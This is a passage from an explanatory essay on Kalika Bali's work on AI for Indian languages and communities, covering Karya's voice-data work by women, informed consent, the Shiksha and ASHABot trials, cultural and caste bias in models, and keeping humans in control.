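Bali and her colleagues had hoped that phone work would suit women who couldn't take jobs outside the home. When they interviewed women who worked on Karya, they found that the work was much harder to do at home than they had hoped. Women recorded only after finishing the housework, and few had any private space. Some worked in bathrooms, and others on the roof at night while everyone slept. Many didn't tell their families. Those who did faced reactions ranging from anger to mockery about becoming an earner.

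*Feeling Proud, Feeling Embarrassed* (Varanasi, Siddarth and colleagues, 2022), which Bali co-authored, found that the work took a toll on women's physical and emotional wellbeing but also gave them more confidence and autonomy. Having their own money was only part of the appeal. Bali told Potts and Kakne that women also wanted to show the world that they were useful. People at school and elsewhere had always told one woman that her dialect was low-class, and recording it gave her confidence that it was fine.

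Bali said technologists could easily dismiss all this as a social problem. She proposed privacy features for women who want to hide the work from their families, and support groups and forums where women could discuss tasks and help each other.

Two experiments by other researchers suggest that she is right about privacy. Jalota's *What prevents Indian housewives from local flexible work opportunities?* describes offering similar voice work to married women in Mumbai, on a different platform. Of those who could work at home, 56% accepted, compared with 27% of those who had to work in a women-only, child-friendly office within five minutes' walk. Higher pay made no difference to the women, although it did to husbands who received similar offers. In a follow-up experiment, the chance to do housework at the same time explained 8 percentage points of the gap between home and office, while restrictions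 on women's movement and on being seen to work explained 12.

Ho and Karandikar's *Improving Female Labor Force Participation through Flexible, Internet-mediated Gig Work in India* provides some evidence against the objection that hidden work leaves the family's rules in place. It reports a randomised trial that used Karya with 1,670 women in and around Kolkata. Only 14.6% of women took up an office job, but about 48% took up one they could do at home, at any hour, while minding children. Ten weeks later, women whose first offer had been more flexible were six percentage points more likely to accept a new job. Any job also made women's views on gender slightly less traditional. The effects are small, but they suggest that such work can give women more freedom.

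Home-based workers also lack access to welfare and other protections because India's new labour codes don't recognise homes as workplaces, according to India Development Review's *Counted, yet excluded*. In February 2026, Bali joined a summit panel on women's unseen work in AI.

### What data workers agree to

Fair pay doesn't guarantee that people understand how their data will be used. When Bali's team collected speech in Odia, the main language of the state of Odisha, they reminded people of the voice assistants on their phones and said the recordings would help build one for Odia. Bali considered this explanation simple and "not incorrect". Most of the women thought the assistant would speak in their own voices, and they expected to tell callers about their language, region and culture.

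The Odia women's misunderstanding was natural, because whether a system reproduces a speaker's voice depends on the technology. Speech recognition learns from many voices without reproducing any of them. A text-to-speech system trained on one person's recordings can sound like that person, so what the women wrongly expected could happen with Meenakshi Munda's voice. A consent form that mentions only "building a voice assistant" doesn't distinguish between the two technologies.

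Bali concluded that researchers who talk about "explainable AI", meaning systems whose decisions people can understand, should also explain AI to the people who supply its data. This is hard, and Karya hasn't solved it either. Its staff told TIME that the best explanation they had found was "teaching the computer to speak Kannada". That is easy to understand, but it could mislead people in the same way as the Odia explanation did, and it doesn't tell them where their recordings may go. The villagers TIME met were recording sentences for a tuberculosis information service, but Karya would also offer the recordings to other AI companies. The workers would get royalties from those sales but have no say in who the buyers were.

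If a correct explanation can leave most listeners with the wrong idea, a signature isn't enough. Researchers would need to ask workers to describe the project in their own words before recording starts, and to ask again when someone wants the data for a new purpose. This would take time and money, which is probably why few do it.

### Local researchers or good listeners

Bali's career suggests that it matters who does the research. Colleagues urged her to work on German instead of Hindi, and reviewers rejected papers that covered only Indian languages. She told Microsoft Research that people at big technology companies built on English data that others had collected years earlier and couldn't imagine having to start from nothing, so these colleagues and reviewers were not necessarily hostile. The field has improved since then, and conferences now have whole tracks for languages with little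 data.

She thinks Indian students have an advantage here because almost all of them speak at least two languages and most speak three or four. They know from daily life that people talk differently to close friends than to strangers. When she recruits, she looks for this kind of "language intuition" more than for formal training in linguistics. But Indian universities waste much of this advantage by teaching linguistics and computer science separately. The bright computer science graduates who come to her laboratory know little about how language works, and the linguists know little about computing. A few leading institutions teach both, but only to a small number of students.

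The best argument for local researchers is that they notice things an outsider wouldn't think to ask about. Someone who mixes Hindi and English at home knows without a survey that many users will do the same. Local researchers also influence which problems get attention. Work on Hindi had to wait for someone who cared about the language, while plenty of people were already working on German.

However, Indian researchers can still be outsiders in parts of India. Bali's team in Bengaluru had translation and speech recognition in mind for Idu Mishmi, just as a team in California might have. Karya's founders knew India well but still reached only dominant-caste men at first. Bali also says junior researchers in India mostly want to work on the same large models as everyone else, although they pay more attention to multilingual problems.

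These examples support the other reading, that her argument requires only people who listen. Anyone can follow the four steps, and Bali has said that people should work on all languages. Markl, Hall-Lew and Lai (2024), in *Language Technologies as if People Mattered*, likewise call for strong interdisciplinary teams that work with language communities, which researchers can do wherever they were born. Communities can judge a technology as well as supply data for it. In *Akal Badi ya Bias* (2024), 15 women from low-income backgrounds in Uttar Pradesh used the Karya app to mark gender bias in Hindi sentences translated by hand from OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo output.

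Bali's argument strictly requires only listening to communities, but someone must first choose which community to listen to. Idu Mishmi speakers were heard because they approached a laboratory that was willing to help. Many of the people who wrote to Bali after her TED talk asked for the same help, and she had to turn them down. Mukhija and colleagues mention one rule for choosing, which gives the most marginalised languages the highest priority, but a laboratory or funder would still have to adopt it. Communities would have more control if their own members ran the research. Even in the Mundari project, which had a Munda academic among its contributors, professors from IIT Kharagpur led the translation work, and Microsoft's account presents that academic mainly as one of the two voices.

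## Hopes and worries about generative AI

Bali hopes that fine-tuning generative AI, which produces text, images or speech, will shorten the time it takes to build something useful. She said on Microsoft Research's podcast in 2024 that she would no longer need "years and years and years" to gather and label data before starting.

She also hopes that AI will support people who serve many others. For the first test of its VeLLM platform, in education, her group built a tool for teachers rather than students. Bali argued that students need teachers to pass on skills for learning as well as information, and that one teacher can help thousands of students over a career. The same reasoning applies to a health worker who looks after a whole village. Her laboratory has built assistants for teachers and health workers, and researchers have tested both in the field. Bali isn't an author of either evaluation,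 but some of her Microsoft colleagues are, so neither is independent of the company.

### Lesson plans for teachers

Bali said in 2024 that Shiksha, the lesson-planning tool that grew out of her team's interviews with teachers, could produce a full plan, including activities and homework, in under seven minutes. Teachers could then ask for changes, such as an easier activity.

*Shiksha Copilot* (Dennison, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2025) evaluated a version in which more people checked the AI's lesson plans before teachers received them. OpenAI's GPT-4o drafted each plan from passages in Karnataka's state textbooks, and curators with a degree in the subject checked it. A smaller model then translated the plan into Kannada, the state's main language, and other curators checked the translation. Most teachers received these plans and could edit them by hand. Only 146 could generate new plans with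 AI, partly because the charity running the project had to manage the cost.

The trial ran from December 2024 to March 2025 with 1,043 teachers in government schools. They had typically spent 45 to 90 minutes on the plans they had to submit, and most finished in under 15 with the tool. Among the 406 who answered surveys before and after the trial, planning time fell by about two hours a week and stress by 0.72 points on a seven-point scale. These teachers were probably more enthusiastic than other users, as about 61% of all users opened the tool on only one day. The surveys also had no comparison group, so other changes during the school year could explain part of the improvement.

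Much of the time saved was on paperwork. Officials require written plans in a fixed five-stage format, and one English teacher said teachers submit the same plans every year "just for records". Officials could have saved some of that time by asking for fewer plans. But teachers also used the suggested activities in class, and one who had mostly lectured before said students were now more involved. Dennison and colleagues didn't measure whether students learned more, so Bali's argument that helping one teacher helps thousands of students remains untested.

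The trial is also a good test of her hopes for fine-tuning. The translator was a fine-tuned version of Sarvam-1, an open model built for Indian languages. The model has two billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The fine-tuning data included matching sentences from English and Kannada textbooks. Curators changed 4.1% of the content blocks in the English plans but 94.4% of those in the Kannada plans. Many translations were too literal or slightly off, such as "glasses" for "mirrors" and "uniformity" for "symmetry".

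The 94.4% comes from only 26 plans and makes the translator look worse than it was, because a block with one wrong word counts the same as a useless one. After the corrections, teachers rated 81% of Kannada plans "very good", not far below the 87% for English. Fine-tuning saved the team from building a translator from scratch, but they still needed people who knew the language and the subject. A team working on Gondi would have much less to start from than one working on Kannada, which has tens of millions of speakers and a full set of schoolbooks.

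### A chatbot for health workers

India relies on nearly a million ASHAs, community health workers who begin with three or four weeks of training. ASHABot, the assistant in Bali's India Today article, answers their questions on WhatsApp. The paper *ASHABot* (Ramjee, Chhokar and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. An ASHA asks a question in Hindi, by voice or text. The software searches government guidelines and training manuals, and GPT-4 writes an answer from the results. If the documents don't contain an answer, the bot replies "I don't know" and forwards the question to several of the nurse-midwives who supervise ASHAs. When at least three of them agree, the ASHA receives their joint answer.

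Before the launch, two doctors rated the accuracy of sample answers at 94% and 85%. Twenty ASHAs and 15 supervisors in Rajasthan then had access to ASHABot for 107 days. The ASHAs sent 1,761 messages, although one woman sent 555 and two sent none. They liked being able to ask things they were too embarrassed to ask a male doctor or a busy supervisor. One had mixed up two babies' vaccines in a crowd, and the bot's advice reassured her. The privacy helped her, but a supervisor should probably hear about a mistake like that.

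Voice input worked less smoothly than Bali's article might suggest. When one ASHA asked about a baby's slow breathing, the software transcribed "saans" (breath) as "saas" (mother-in-law). GPT-4 still interpreted her question correctly, but some ASHAs avoided asking critical questions by voice because they feared such errors.

The human backup mostly failed. ASHABot forwarded 264 questions, about 16% of the medical ones, and the supervisors agreed on answers to only 19. Those answers took 59 hours on average, by which time the ASHAs had usually found the information elsewhere. Supervisors received nothing for the extra work, and some worried that others would judge them for a wrong answer. The trial was small and didn't measure anyone's health, but it strongly suggests that an assistant like this can answer most routine questions, while giving little support for relying on overworked staff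 to handle the rest.

### Who can build the models

In 2022, Bali worried most that small communities would have to wait for a university or company to build technology for them. She gave Potts and Kakne the examples of communities in Finland and the Russian Arctic. These communities could once build a translator with open-source tools, their own data and a little guidance, but they can't get the computing power to train a large model. A community could go back to the older tools, but people may have stopped maintaining them, and they may not work with newer software designed around large models.

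One remedy that interests her is quantization, which stores each of a model's parameters less precisely. A model the size of Sarvam-1 takes up about four gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, but only about one at four bits. This usually reduces quality somewhat, but it could let the model run on a cheap phone without an internet connection. However, it doesn't address Bali's worry about who can afford to train a model, because quantization only makes models cheaper to run.

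Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, do more to address that worry, because a community can fine-tune one instead of training its own. The Shiksha team fine-tuned one using LoRA, a method that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, so it needs much less computing power. Open-weight models have improved greatly since 2022, and Bali's claim that a small community has to wait for a large organisation is now too strong.

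She is still partly right. Someone with money had to train Sarvam-1 on Indian languages first, and a community whose language was missing from the training data would start at a large disadvantage. The Shiksha team also had Microsoft engineers, charitable funding and GPT-4 to help match the textbook sentences. They still used the small open model only for translation and used GPT-4o for the writing.

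Bali told Potts and Kakne that she believed the people building large models did not want to make the world less equal, and might just need to be more aware of their effects. This may well be true of most researchers, but it offers little comfort to a small community, because a company can neglect a language without ill will when other languages bring in more money.

Microsoft would probably profit if assistants like Shiksha and ASHABot spread through India's schools and clinics. It sells the cloud services that Shiksha uses to read and search textbooks, and it is a major investor in OpenAI, whose models write the answers in both assistants. The tools may still be good for teachers and health workers, but Microsoft has a reason to prefer ones that keep people on its services. Bali's laboratory does give away some of its work, including the software framework behind ASHABot, but users of free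 software that calls a paid model are still exposed to that model's price.

Bali put the worry more strongly at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. She said that building something in one context and exporting it everywhere else without adaptation was "in effect, colonialism", according to Outlook Business' *In India, Caste Not Race Is the Primary Social Reality* (2026). This is compatible with her earlier faith in people's intentions, because a company could do it without meaning harm. But adaptation is a fairly low standard. Shiksha and ASHABot easily meet it, since local organisations helped to shape both, yet both depend on an American company's models.

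### An outsider's view of India

Bali's best-known example of a model that gets India wrong came from her colleague Sameer Segal, who was using generative AI to make bedtime stories for his daughter. Bali said that if you moved *Frozen* to the southern state of Kerala, you would get the beaches and the coconut trees, but also a blond princess in a gown. The text was usually much better than the pictures. A model could retell Little Red Riding Hood very well in an Indian setting, but the pictures didn't match.

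*Kahani* (Hamna, Sudharsan and colleagues, 2024), a paper Bali co-wrote, describes this as an "outsider's gaze". It also shows that models can put too many Indian details in a picture as well as too few. When asked for a South Indian girl in a park, two image generators both covered her in an unreasonable amount of jewellery.

Their storytelling tool, Kahani, uses the text model to make up for gaps in the image model's knowledge. Given a story idea set in Dalhousie, GPT-4 Turbo first identifies the town as a hill station in the Himalayan state of Himachal Pradesh and lists what one might find there. It then writes the story, describes each character's looks and clothes, and divides the plot into four scenes. Finally, it turns each scene into instructions for the image generator, replacing local terms such as "Himachali cap" with visual descriptions so that the image generator doesn't need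 to recognize the terms.

Eighteen parents and teachers each compared two of Kahani's stories with versions from ChatGPT and its image generator, DALL-E 3, without knowing which tool had made each one. Kahani did better or equally well in 27 of the 36 comparisons. Participants noticed blond hair and white skin in ChatGPT's pictures, even when the characters had Indian names.

The result is less decisive than it sounds, because the 27 include ties and the score covers only cultural detail and how the pictures look. Participants' ratings of the plot didn't differ significantly between the tools. ChatGPT also received no special instructions about culture, while Kahani's prompts contain many. A determined user could probably have got better pictures from ChatGPT by typing in the same details. But Hamna and colleagues object to this extra work, which a user in a Western country seldom has to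 do.

To find out what models know about India, Bali and other colleagues first had to learn what Indians consider important. This is hard because people rarely think of their own food or greetings as culture. *DOSA* (Seth, Ahuja and colleagues, 2024) therefore used a survey and a guessing game. Survey participants from 18 states named 267 foods, festivals, places, crafts and other things that mattered where they came from. Pairs of people from the same state then played a version of Taboo. One player could give up to five clues without using synonyms, and the other had two guesses and could not ask questions. The game also reminded people of other items, and they suggested another 348 afterwards.

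Seth and colleagues then gave the players' clues to four language models from 2023, told them which state each item came from and allowed them two guesses. These are the results for the survey items in five of the states, including GPT-4's best and worst:

| State | Items | GPT-4 | PaLM 2 | Llama 2 | Falcon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kerala | 16 | 75% | 69% | 62% | 19% |
| Haryana | 12 | 58% | 83% | 42% | 8% |
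| Bihar | 12 | 50% | 75% | 50% | 16% |
| Assam | 11 | 45% | 36% | 18% | 0% |
| Chhattisgarh | 9 | 22% | 11% | 11% | 0% |

With so few items per state, one lucky guess can change a score a lot. GPT-4's 22% for Chhattisgarh is two items out of nine. The broader pattern is more reliable. The models did much worse on the items that people remembered after the game, which were less famous. They also confused similar things. Women fast for their husbands' long lives at both Teej and Karwa Chauth, but the models tended to answer Karwa Chauth, which Bollywood films have made famous, even when the clues and the state pointed to Teej.

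Newer models would probably score higher, so the scores are a poor guide to AI in 2026. But the Teej mistake suggests that an "outsider" view of India need not be a Western one. A model that has learned about India from films and popular websites may describe the best-known parts of its culture correctly and still give an outsider's view of Assam or Chhattisgarh.

### Bias without an agreed definition

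Bali thinks researchers have taken their idea of gender bias mostly from the West and from languages like English. When she described her work with Karya on datasets for Indian languages, she said the first problem was "how to define gender bias". Grammar is one reason English definitions don't carry over well. "The doctor has arrived" doesn't reveal the doctor's sex in English, but the Hindi verb normally does, so a system translating the sentence into Hindi has to pick one. A test designed for English might look for "he" and "she" and miss this.

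If people can't agree on what bias is, nobody can prove that a system is free of it, because a model that one group considers fair may seem biased to another. Systems can still differ in how biased they are, and measuring bias can still be useful. The women who marked Hindi sentences for *Akal Badi ya Bias* may not speak for all of India, but their judgements can tell a developer what women like them object to. If other groups disagree, the developer has to decide whose view counts for that product and should be open about that choice. Some failures, such as the princess in Kerala, are obvious to everyone without a theory of bias.

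### Caste

At the February 2026 summit, Bali gave an example of a harm that Western definitions can miss. "As an Indian, race is not my primary social concern. Caste is," Outlook Business quotes her as saying. She added that most models developed in the West have little understanding of caste dynamics. She suggested that most people who build these models come from similar backgrounds and treat their own norms as universal, though she called this an assumption.

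Her remark could mean that models lack information about how caste works, such as the fact that a surname can reveal a person's caste. It could also mean that models repeat caste prejudice learned from their training data, and that safeguards designed with race in mind fail to catch it. Only the first meaning fits the magazine's headline, in which Western AI is "blind" to caste. The second problem would be worse, and adding more information about India wouldn't necessarily fix it. Text written by Indians can contain caste prejudice too, so an Indian company's model could have the same problem. One way to check would be to give a model job applications that are identical except for surnames from different castes, and compare its recommendations.

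Bali gave no measurements in the quoted remarks, and the DOSA study can't provide them because it grouped people by state and left caste for future work. Her point is plausible, but the studies she has worked on support it only indirectly, by showing that models cover some parts of Indian society much better than others.

Bali doesn't want caste treated as a special Indian requirement. She rejected the idea of a "Global South problem" and said that whatever people build has to work for the entire world. She probably means that a model that fails in India is faulty, and that its makers should find the fault with their ordinary tests. Read this way, her position need not conflict with her call for deliberate work on neglected languages. She asked for evaluation methods and benchmarks that work across cultures.

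### Keeping humans in control

When Huizinga asked how society should adapt to generative AI, Bali called it a very powerful tool and said that "humans must always have the agency over it". She compared it to the internet, which has done a lot of harm but now has regulations and some agreement about good and bad uses. She said that nobody thinks deepfakes are good, and that society could start from that sort of consensus to work out which rules are missing. She didn't propose a specific rule. Her example shows that agreement isn't enough, since people still make deepfakes although almost everyone disapproves.

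The two assistants show what human agency can look like in practice. Teachers edited only about 1.5% of their Shiksha plans in the software, but in interviews they described changing the plans in their heads and adding activities from colleagues and WhatsApp groups. Many had taught for well over ten years and knew what would work in their classrooms. One mathematics teacher wouldn't trust AI to deliver lessons because "it doesn't know the background of my students."

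The ASHAs had less training to rely on. Ramjee and colleagues warned them that ASHABot could make mistakes and told them to consult their supervisors when unsure. Many checked its answers at first, but they did so less often as the answers turned out to be right. ASHAs said they would be more inclined to believe the bot than a supervisor if the two disagreed. The bot's welcome messages mentioned the state health ministry, and one woman explained that "whatever the government says is correct."

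The most active user was more sceptical, but she rejected correct advice. ASHABot's advice was to take iron tablets in the morning on an empty stomach, but she believed they should be taken at night after food. Her supervisor agreed with her, so she kept to the wrong advice. A rule that humans must stay in charge doesn't give people the knowledge they need to tell when a tool is wrong and when they are.

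Bali doesn't discuss catastrophic risks or a loss of control over AI in either of her two long interviews. HAL, the computer that turns on its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, comes up in both, but mainly because it drew her to speech technology as a girl. When Huizinga joked about HAL refusing to open the doors, Bali laughed along. She did talk about safety at the 2026 summit, but the remarks Outlook Business quotes concern caste, culture and unequal power. Neither interviewer asked her directly about the larger risks, so none of this shows that she dismisses them. Her description of AI as a tool suits a lesson planner better than a system that carries out long tasks on its own, and she doesn't explain in these interviews how people would keep agency over such a system.
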